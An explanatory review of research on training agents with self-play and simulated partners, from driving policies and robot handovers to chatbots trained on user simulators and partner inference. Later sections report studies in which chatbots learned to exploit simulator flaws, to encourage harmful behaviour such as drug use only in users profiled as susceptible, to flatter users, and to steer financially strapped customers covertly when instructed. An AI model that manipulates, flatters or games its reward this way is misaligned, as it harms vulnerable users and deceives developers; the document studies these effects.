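*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used no recorded driving. The team, at Apple, trained one policy over 1.6 billion km in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, which took just under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. The method relies on varied training partners, as Fictitious Co-Play does in Overcooked, but gets the variety from a single network.

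The reward has nine terms, including ones for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, driving smoothly and stopping at red lights. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for most of these terms. A driver with a low weight on red lights tends to run them, and a few drivers go against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the driver it controls but not those of the others, so it can't rely on the others driving the same way. The researchers also had up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments.

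People still supplied some of the conventions here as rules. One reward term favours driving in the lane's marked direction, and the policy's input includes that direction. This may be why the policy could drive in both left-hand and right-hand traffic.

The policy beat the best previous results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. Rules controlled the other cars, although the paper's abstract describes tests "amidst human drivers". In two of the benchmarks, these cars used versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed according to its distance from the car ahead. In one of those two, the cars followed the recorded paths of human drivers. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes of that benchmark, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five.

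The policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents in traffic made up of its own copies, all set to drive safely. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, for comparison, a figure of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for people in the United States. The two figures are not directly comparable, because human drivers have to deal with strangers.

The approach is hard to reproduce. Sisask and colleagues followed much of the GIGAFLOW recipe with a network a tenth of the size. On one benchmark, their better model scored 30 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW scored 93. Their simulator marked each red light with a line across the incoming lane only, so some cars learned to avoid the penalty by driving round the line through oncoming traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) adds that random weights don't remove the design work, because someone still has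 to choose their range.

Cornelisse and colleagues compared their method with plain self-play and imitation but not with GIGAFLOW, so their results don't show which of the two is safer. Their method needs much less computing and reward design than GIGAFLOW. *SPACeR* (2025) takes a third approach, anchoring self-play to a large model of human driving. It names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads.

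### Replayed cars do not react

Human replay is a limited test of whether a policy can share the road with people, because the recorded drivers can't brake for the car, wave it through or be confused by it. A policy that cuts in may pass if the gap happens to be wide enough, even though a real driver might have swerved.

A policy can also specialise in replayed traffic. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained among replayed cars caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay runs, a lower rate than any self-play policy. The rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. By contrast, *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic.

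Rule-based cars do react, though not as people do. Cornelisse and colleagues tried both kinds of traffic in 200 difficult scenes where paths cross, running each scene ten times:

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
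| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The human data helped less in rule-based traffic, where the other cars could react. With 3 hours of data, the improvement there was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the benefit in the main test may therefore depend on the other cars never giving way.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested plain self-play drivers in 1,000 other difficult scenes. The drivers scored 59 out of 100 among copies of themselves, 45 among rule-based cars and 37 among replayed ones. Replayed traffic is harder to drive in, which explains part of the drop, since a rule-based planner that never trained with any partner also fell from 29 to 21. Collisions are clearer evidence of overfitting. Over 100 billion training steps, the at-fault collision rate among copies stayed near zero, while the rate among rule-based cars was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve.

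None of these four simulation studies had a person drive alongside the policy. Cornelisse and colleagues call transfer to the road an open question, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say their policy would first need methods for moving from simulation to reality. That policy also received the positions of nearby cars directly, whereas a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses part of this problem by training on simulated camera images. Sisask and colleagues intend to put their policy in a real car in Tartu, but its collision rate is still too high.

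At least one commercial system uses self-play in training. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes training its SuperDrive system this way. A separate safety layer checks planned paths for collisions before the truck follows one, so even a good safety record on the road would not show how the learned policy behaves around people without that layer.

### A handover that starts one second late

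A convention can be as simple as when to start moving. In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to take a parcel from a partner that learned alongside it. The partner shared the robot's reward and lost points by waiting, so it always began its offer immediately. In one of two training runs, the robot completed 95% of handovers with its own partner and 96% with the partner from the other run, but only 31% with new scripted partners. When the researchers delayed its own partner's start by one second and changed nothing else, success fell to 6% (34% in the other run). Training with saved earlier versions of the partner had not prevented this, because they all started at the same moment. The researchers then trained the robot further while randomly delaying the partner by up to one second. Success with the scripted partners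 rose to 80%, compared with 35% after the same amount of extra training without delays. It also rose from 24% to 77% with partners that started later than any delay used in training, although all of these partners were simulated.

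## Chatbots trained and tested on simulated users

The robot in the handover experiment failed because its training partner had always started on time. A chatbot can similarly come to depend on its user's habits, such as a customer giving an order number before being asked. Developers use user simulators, which are language models that play the user, to train chatbots and to test them, including for safety.

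### How a language model plays the user

The usual way to simulate a user is to prompt a language model with a goal and the conversation so far, and ask it for the user's next message. But as Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIMESIS*, developers train most language models to be helpful and explicit, while real users can be vague, impatient or uncooperative. The alternative is behaviour cloning applied to text, in which the simulator learns from real conversations to predict what the person wrote next, rather than what the assistant replied.

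An assistant can then learn from whole conversations with the simulator. Let $z$ be the user's goal, and let $o_t$ be everything written up to the user's message number $t$. The two models take turns:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t), \qquad u_{t+1} \sim P_U(\cdot \mid z, o_t, a_t).$$

The assistant $\pi_\theta$ writes a reply $a_t$ without seeing the goal. The simulator $P_U$ does know the goal, and writes the next message $u_{t+1}$. When the conversation ends, it receives a reward $R$, and training adjusts the assistant to increase the average reward:

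$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(z, u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_n, a_n)\big].$$

The simulator therefore determines which conversations the assistant practises. It can also have flaws that the assistant learns to exploit. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that agrees with the assistant's errors, so the assistant is rewarded for winning approval without solving the task. Some models trained on simulated feedback have learned to manipulate users.

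### Changing only the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulator matters by training copies of one small assistant with different simulators and keeping everything else the same. The assistant was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five exchanges. Two other language models read each conversation, along with the user's goal, and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The training algorithm compared the scores of five conversations with the same goal and made the replies in the higher-scoring ones more likely.

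The main simulators all came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One had only a prompt telling it to role-play a user. The researchers trained another on the users' messages in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models.

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns. Counting a tie as half a win, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of choices against the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so its training made no detectable difference to people's choices. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% against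 the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the role-play-trained one (53.4% to 61.1%).

Participants often described the assistant trained with the fitted simulator as more personal and attentive to context, though some found it too long or too literary. Its advantage was modest, since people still preferred the untrained assistant in about two out of five choices.

Every training conversation with the fitted simulator opened with a message that a real person had written, while the role-playing model in this comparison wrote its own openings. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from realistic first requests rather than realistic later replies.

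### Personas, size and type of task

Suh and colleagues tested more simulators on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that they kept out of training. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and language models check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The assistant that meets more requirements wins the comparison.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained assistant |
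|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play, real first message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| The same with a newer 14-billion model | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| The same with a newer 32-billion model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fitted, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Fitted, 14 billion parameters | 61.5% | 68.4% |
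| Fitted, 32 billion parameters | 64.8% | 75.0% |

Real first messages account for only part of the advantage. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator still won 60.0% of comparisons against the assistant whose role-playing partner also started from real messages.

The personas were instructions for the simulator to be impatient, type carelessly or ask about things the assistant could not do. Suh and colleagues credit them with part of the assistant's improvement, but most of it came from the real first messages. In a direct comparison, adding personas gave a win rate of only 51.0%, which could easily be chance.

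A larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but not more like a user. Larger fitted simulators did produce better assistants, although only the step from 14 to 32 billion parameters made a clear difference. After fitting, a larger model predicts real users' messages more accurately, so the assistant trains on more realistic conversations.

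The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended tasks. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with role-play, and 10.2 points more in editing. In maths and coding, the difference was not statistically significant. These tasks usually have a correct answer, so success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

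The researchers also trained an assistant without a simulator, rewarding it only for its next reply in a real conversation. On WildBench, it did about as well as the assistant trained with the fitted 14-billion-parameter simulator, winning 49.3% of their comparisons. WildBench favours this method because it also tests a single reply in a real conversation. Still, the result suggests that exposure to real users' messages matters at least as much as practising whole conversations, and a role-playing simulator provides little such exposure.

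### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

Suh and colleagues next swapped simulators between training and testing, much as researchers swap partners in cross-play. They included another fitted simulator that no assistant had trained with. It learned from later WildChat conversations, in which people used different OpenAI models. The judges' scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with real openings and personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
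|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real first message and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fitted to later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

With the role-playing simulator, the three trained assistants performed almost identically. With the fitted simulator, the assistant trained on role-play fell almost 10 points behind. A developer who tested that assistant only with the simulator it was trained on would have missed this gap. In a related comparison, the gap grew as conversations with the fitted simulator got longer.

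Suh and colleagues propose such tests as a cheap substitute for trials with people. The ranking agrees with their human study, but the size of the gains does not. The role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one even with the unfamiliar simulator, but people noticed no improvement. The same models judged this test and gave the rewards in training, so the assistant may partly have learned to produce responses that those models score highly.

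### Replacing the simulated customer with people

A simulator can also distort the test of an agent that never trained with it. Zhou and colleagues examined this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up and change records, and it passes if the database ends up in the expected state. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers recruited 451 people to play that role on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The people and simulators got the same instructions and dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

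They summarised how closely each simulator resembled people in an index from 0 to 100:

$$\text{Index} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + E + 100\,(1 - C)\big).$$

The four $D$ scores cover communication style, how the user gives information, how the user deals with uncertainty, and reactions when things go wrong. $E$ measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. $C$ is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, across five levels of task difficulty. Each $D$ score averages several features, and the score for one feature is

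$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100,$$

where $M$ is the simulator's value and $H$ the human one. For example, 49.0% of the messages that GPT-4o wrote as a customer contained polite wording, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. This gives a score of about 48 for politeness.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared three separate groups of participants, so its shortfall is much larger than the ordinary variation between groups. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst on communication style, where it scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4.

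More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically, except within the GPT series. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5 and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated users little better than an 8-billion-parameter model did.

### Too polite, too complete and slow to object

Zhou and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o show how a simulated customer can differ from a real one:

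| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A new approach or alternative request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person playing the customer typed only a name and a postcode, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number and named the refund method. The person needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three.

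In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The person repeatedly wrote that it was wrong, without explaining why. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add bags to the reservation it had found. An agent that makes mistakes has an easier time with a customer like that. However, these are selected examples, and the researchers counted reactions by matching words, without checking that each one followed an error.

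*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences when users asked for help with travel, recipes, gifts or learning a skill. The study compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones. Simulated users gave only positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25.1% for people, and promised to follow the advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6%. They also wrote almost five times as much per turn. The two groups did not always talk to the same assistant models, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

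People seldom praise a chatbot in ordinary use. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label users' reactions in WildChat conversations. The model labeled 14.2% of the reactions as criticism, 1.3% as praise and the rest as neutral.

### How much easier the test becomes

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with general-purpose simulators. Its completion rates were lower than with humans when the customer was one of four models built specifically to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the models' trouble following complicated task instructions, not to greater realism, since the models also had low index scores.

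Newer models may inflate an agent's success rate more when they play the customer. Phan and colleagues report success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading models as the customer, compared with 63.6% with human customers. They name GPT-5.5 as the agent, but their human figure is identical to the one from the earlier study, which used GPT-5.2. If they reused that figure, part of the gap could come from a better agent rather than easier customers.

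These results could occur even if the agent can't tell simulated users and real people apart, because an agent that always acts the same way will succeed more often when customers supply what it needs. But a language model could also detect a simulator from its long, polite messages and treat it differently. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

τ-bench's pass-or-fail result is also an imperfect measure of success. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. Some of this disagreement may arise because a customer cannot see whether the database is correct. The simulator's own ratings don't solve the problem, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did, on a scale that spans two points.

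A more detailed prompt did not fix the simulator either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans. But it expressed uncertainty too often, and its overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human customers were also playing a role, as paid participants in the United States. The researchers kept only conversations in which another language model judged that the participants had followed their instructions well enough. Customers with their own money at stake may be even less patient.

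### CollabLLM: a role-playing simulator that helped

Training with a role-playing simulator can nevertheless produce an assistant that people prefer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted assistants to ask about unclear requests instead of guessing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, while GPT-4o-mini played the user. Their method scores a reply $m_j$ by what happens after it:

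$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h_j, m_j, f \mid g)\big].$$

Here $h_j$ is the conversation so far, $g$ is the user's goal, and $f$ is a possible continuation. The researchers estimated the average by simulating three continuations of up to two turns each. The reward $R^*$ combines success at the task with a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant is, and subtracts a penalty for long conversations. A clarifying question that leaves the task undone gets no reward by itself, but it can score well once the simulated user has answered it.

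In one study, 201 people each wrote a document over at least eight turns with CollabLLM, the untrained model, or the untrained model with a prompt that encouraged questions. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Its users spent 10.4% less time than those with the untrained model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted model, which some participants found repetitive.

The trained model did not always ask for clarification at the right times. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 52.8% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model. But it answered clear questions directly only 72.3% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the untrained model. Some participants also complained that it asked for information they had already given.

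### Why the two studies disagree

The wording of the role-play prompt is unlikely to be the reason, because Suh and colleagues adapted their prompt from the one Wu and colleagues used. Both include instructions for the simulator to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes.

The rewards differed more. Suh and colleagues' judges scored helpfulness, while Wu and colleagues also rewarded engagement and brevity. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a program without giving all the details. A reply that guessed the missing details scored higher on immediate helpfulness, but one that asked about them scored higher on the reward that accounted for later turns. CollabLLM may therefore have improved because its training rewarded a useful habit, even though the simulated user was not very realistic.

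The simulators also had different information. For writing tasks, Wu and colleagues gave their simulator a finished article representing the document the user wanted, so it could withhold specific details until the assistant asked. Suh and colleagues' simulators had only a short summary of the user's goal. Document writing was also one of CollabLLM's training tasks, whereas Suh and colleagues trained on general requests and tested with people on writing tasks.

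The human studies may also have favoured different behaviour. Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at every turn, so a complete draft might have looked better than a question that would only help later. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply, so neither assistant could fully control its course. Wu and colleagues' participants spent the whole conversation with one assistant and could judge where its questions led.

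These explanations are compatible, and neither study can separate them. Wu and colleagues compared CollabLLM only with versions of the same model that had not been trained with a simulator, so a fitted simulator might have helped more. An experiment that trained models with CollabLLM's reward but different simulators, then tested them with people, would settle the matter.

As with CollabLLM, tests with people confirmed the gains of UserRL, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026). UserRL is a 2025 system that trains agents with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning.

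Phan and colleagues have since built a simulator that combines real conversations with 13 difficult habits, such as changing requirements midway or refusing to clarify a request. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 points across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They did better with all nine unfamiliar users in the test, but those users were language models too. Suh and colleagues' role-play-trained assistant also improved with unfamiliar simulators, by a much larger margin on its own scale, but people then noticed no difference.

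## Agents that learned to tell their partners apart

Training rewards an agent for inferring what kind of partner it has only if the best actions differ between kinds and the agent meets each kind often enough for the difference to matter.

### What detection is worth

An invented example shows how much an agent could gain. Suppose it has two policies to choose from. Policy A scores 10 with bots and 2 with humans, and policy B scores 6 with both. If a share $p$ of the training partners are human, policy A averages $10 - 8p$ and policy B averages 6. An agent that always recognises its partner can use A with bots and B with humans, which averages $10 - 4p$. The value of telling them apart is what this adds to the better single policy:

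$$\text{value}(p) = (10 - 4p) - \max(10 - 8p,\ 6).$$

| Humans among training partners | Best single policy | With perfect detection | Value of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (A) | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 9.2 (A) | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 6 (A or B) | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | 6 (B) | 6.4 | 0.4 |

If training includes no humans, the agent gains nothing by learning to detect them, however badly policy A does with people later. It would also gain nothing if policy B scored 10 with bots, because it could then use B with everyone. The figures assume that the agent recognises its partner immediately and without error, so a real agent would gain less.

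### Updating the odds

If the agent can judge only by its partner's actions, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the partner is human after $t$ actions:

$$\frac{P(\text{human} \mid a_1, \ldots, a_t)}{P(\text{bot} \mid a_1, \ldots, a_t)} = \frac{P(\text{human})}{P(\text{bot})} \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{P(a_k \mid \text{human}, h_k)}{P(a_k \mid \text{bot}, h_k)}.$$

Here $a_k$ is the partner's $k$-th action, and $h_k$ is everything that happened before it. Each action multiplies the odds that the partner is human by how many times more likely a human was than a bot to take that action.

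Suppose a tenth of partners are human, and people pause three times as often as bots at a certain point in the game. The odds that a partner is human start at 1 to 9. One pause raises them to 1 to 3, a second makes them even, and a third raises them to 3 to 1. In the invented example, policy B becomes the better choice once the odds are better than even, so the agent should switch to it after the third pause.

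A neural network doesn't have to calculate these odds explicitly, but training with a mix of partners rewards it for acting roughly as if it did. If an agent trains only with bots, the odds start at zero and no amount of evidence can raise them, so it isn't rewarded for spotting people. It may still adjust to a slow person if it has trained with slow bots, as the Fictitious Co-Play agent in Overcooked probably did, but it would treat a slow bot the same way.

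A language model, by contrast, may already know from its training text how people and chatbots differ. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that language models can partly identify which family of models they are talking to, and are better at recognising their own. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) directly tests whether a model can tell people from machines by giving it two transcripts and asking which one has a human witness. Training with simulated users doesn't reward a model for using this knowledge, but it may not remove it.

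### Varied opponents in the prisoner's dilemma

A recent experiment shows how training with a mix of partners can lead agents to infer what kind of partner they have. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on games of 100 rounds. The opponent was another learning agent in half of the games and a fixed player in the other half. Each fixed player had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round.

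The agents trained against a mix of opponents without being told which one they faced, so they had to infer each opponent's strategy from its moves. They learned to cooperate with each other. Agents trained only against another learner ended up defecting, as did agents trained against the same mix but told at the start whom they faced.

Weis and colleagues traced how the cooperation arose. An agent trained against varied fixed players learned to adapt to its opponent during a game. When the researchers froze that agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent exploited this adaptability by steering the frozen agent into cooperating on unfair terms. When two of these exploiters were trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The label probably prevented this because an agent that knows its opponent from the start does not need to learn to adapt during the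 game.

### A kitchen agent that learns its partner's speed

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked in an agent's memory for evidence that it was inferring what its partner was like. They used Overcooked, with bots that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. In training, each bot waited one to nine time steps between actions, with a separate waiting time for each job. The test used new combinations of waiting times from zero to ten steps.

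The agent had one extra action, which set its partner's job. Knowing how fast the partner was at each job was therefore useful, but the agent was not directly rewarded for knowing it. The agent was a recurrent network, whose memory is an internal state that it updates at every step. With unfamiliar partners, it delivered more soup overall than either a network without memory or a recurrent network trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at.

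To find out what the memory contained, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a fact from a network's internal state. They recorded the agent's memory in games with 46 partners and trained probes to predict each partner's speed at each job. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers. They became more accurate as the game went on, but how accurate depended on the agent's training:

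| Partners in training | Could the agent set its partner's job? | Probe accuracy later in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Yes | Highest |
| One | Yes | Intermediate |
| Varied | No | Lowest |

Training with varied partners was therefore not enough. The agent that couldn't influence its partner stored less about the partner's speed than an agent that had trained with only one partner. This was probably not for lack of evidence, because the researchers had the partner change jobs halfway so that the agent could see it do both. The agent's own speed also mattered. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the agent faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work alone. Both findings fit the invented example, in which information about a partner is useful only if it changes what the agent should do.

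A probe can find information that the agent doesn't use. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)* describes an attempt to change a recurrent agent's stored belief about its partner's intentions, which slightly shifted the agent's next action but not its longer-term behaviour. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a related gap in language models, between representing a partner's expertise and beginning to act on it. In the kitchen, the agent's choice of jobs suggests that it did use the information it had stored.

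Stronger evidence comes from a test that switched the agent's partner midway. For the first 300 of 600 steps, the agent worked with a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving. A partner with the opposite strengths then took over, without any signal to the agent. Soup production recovered after the switch in all three kitchens tested. The agent had mostly assigned the first partner to ingredients, and it mostly assigned the second to serving. Its memory also came to resemble its memory in games entirely with the second kind of partner. Half of its training games had already included a switch at an unpredictable moment.

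In another experiment, the agent could see only its own square and what it was carrying, so it had to judge its partner by the results. The partner only prepared ingredients and took random actions anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. A recurrent agent trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for a network without memory.

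### Chatbots that manipulated only some users

A chatbot can learn to use such differences against its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers train a model on users' ratings. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and old model by current standards. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, training made replies like those in the top sixteenth more likely and replies like those in the bottom sixteenth less likely.

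In the therapy setting, simulated users described problems such as gambling, drug use or anger. Only some of them, the susceptible users, rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible users and to give appropriate advice to everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. In one example, with 10% susceptible users in training, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take some to stay awake at work. His profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, and the model told him to take the drug. When the researchers changed the profile to describe an independent user, the model behaved harmlessly.

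The profile made susceptible users easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other clues, with half of the users susceptible:

| What distinguished susceptible users | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour in the profile (red or blue) | Model learned to target them faster than with the original profiles |
| Clear hints in the first message, no profile | Model also learned faster |
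| Faint hints in the first message, no profile | Model struggled with one reply, but not with two |
| Nothing until they reacted to the chatbot | Harmful conversations with 75% of susceptible users and 20% of others |

The colour result shows that the clue doesn't have to be related to susceptibility, as long as the two appear together in training. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed learning by making the model more careful at first. In the last case, the model could learn about a user only from the conversation, and it made many mistakes.

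Those mistakes would matter more if susceptible users were rare. If 2% of users were susceptible and the 75% and 20% rates stayed the same, about 93% of harmful conversations would be with users who dislike them. The model would need much stronger evidence that a user was susceptible before manipulation increased its expected reward, because the odds would start at 1 to 49. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the rates to depend on how common susceptible users are. Their finding about a 2% minority therefore applies to a model that sees a revealing user profile, not to one that has to infer the trait from conversation alone.

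Every partner in this study and the kitchen experiments was a bot, so neither shows that an agent can tell humans from bots. The agents learned to tell fast bots from slow ones, or simulated users who rewarded manipulation from those who did not. An agent would probably treat a real person the way it had learned to treat bots with similar traits. A chatbot could therefore manipulate someone just because they resemble a susceptible simulated user.

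Common safeguards did not reliably prevent targeting. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop it, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on benchmarks of flattery and toxicity, which seldom contain the clues that trigger the behaviour.

### From targeting some users to agreeing with all of them

A deployed model later changed after training on real users' ratings, but the change was general. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI began withdrawing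 the update after three days. The model's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Whether a model targets some users or flatters everyone may depend on the information available to it. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to be empathetic. The model talked with a simulated user, whose emotional state at the end set the reward. Some simulated users had a hidden goal of being told they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0% to 50%.

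They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the poster was at fault. The untrained model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, and every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training raised it by 3 to 4 points. The rate rose almost as much for posters who asked the model to be honest as for those who made no request (11.1 points compared with 12.7, averaged over the runs with about a quarter or half validation-seekers).

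The model might have lost the ability to tell who was at fault, or it might have kept that ability and become readier to endorse everyone. Signal-detection theory separates these possibilities. Let $H$ be the endorsement rate for posters who were not at fault and $F$ the rate for those who were, and let $z$ convert a rate into a position on the standard bell curve:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big].$$

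The value $d'$ measures how well the model's endorsements separate the two groups, and a lower $c$ means that it endorses more readily. The untrained model endorsed 61% of posters who were not at fault, with a $d'$ of about 0.69 and a $c$ of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46, while $d'$ rose slightly, by 0.12, so the model still distinguished between the groups but endorsed both more readily.

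When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly limited undeserved endorsements to users who wanted validation. It endorsed at least 96% of posters with that goal, whether or not they were at fault. When posters had other goals, it endorsed those at fault less often than the untrained model did.

The odds rule helps explain the difference. A user's opening message predicted the hidden goal with a balanced accuracy of only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. If a clue is right 63% of the time for both groups, it multiplies the odds by 1.7. When about one user in four seeks validation, as is usual, a clue pointing that way raises the odds that the user is a validation-seeker from about 1:3 to 1:1.8, so the user is still more likely to want something else. Training also did little to discourage endorsing everyone, because the model rarely tried challenging a user,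 and so training seldom tested whether that would earn a higher reward.

Williams and colleagues' model, in contrast, partly distinguished between simulated users whose first messages were identical. Half of these users were susceptible, and the others did not reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, so the model had more to gain from telling them apart. Zhang and colleagues used one main model and one family of simulators, and neither study included real users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did study people, in the US, the UK and India. It measured how often models used manipulative tactics and how these tactics affected participants, but it did not train models on their reactions.

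### Targeting on instruction

Newer models can also target vulnerable users because of an instruction, without any training that rewards it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 everyday situations. They recorded which of two options each model recommended by default, then instructed it to promote the other one without the customer's knowledge. In one case, an airline customer who said money was very tight had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without the instruction, the model always recommended the refund. With it, the model cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

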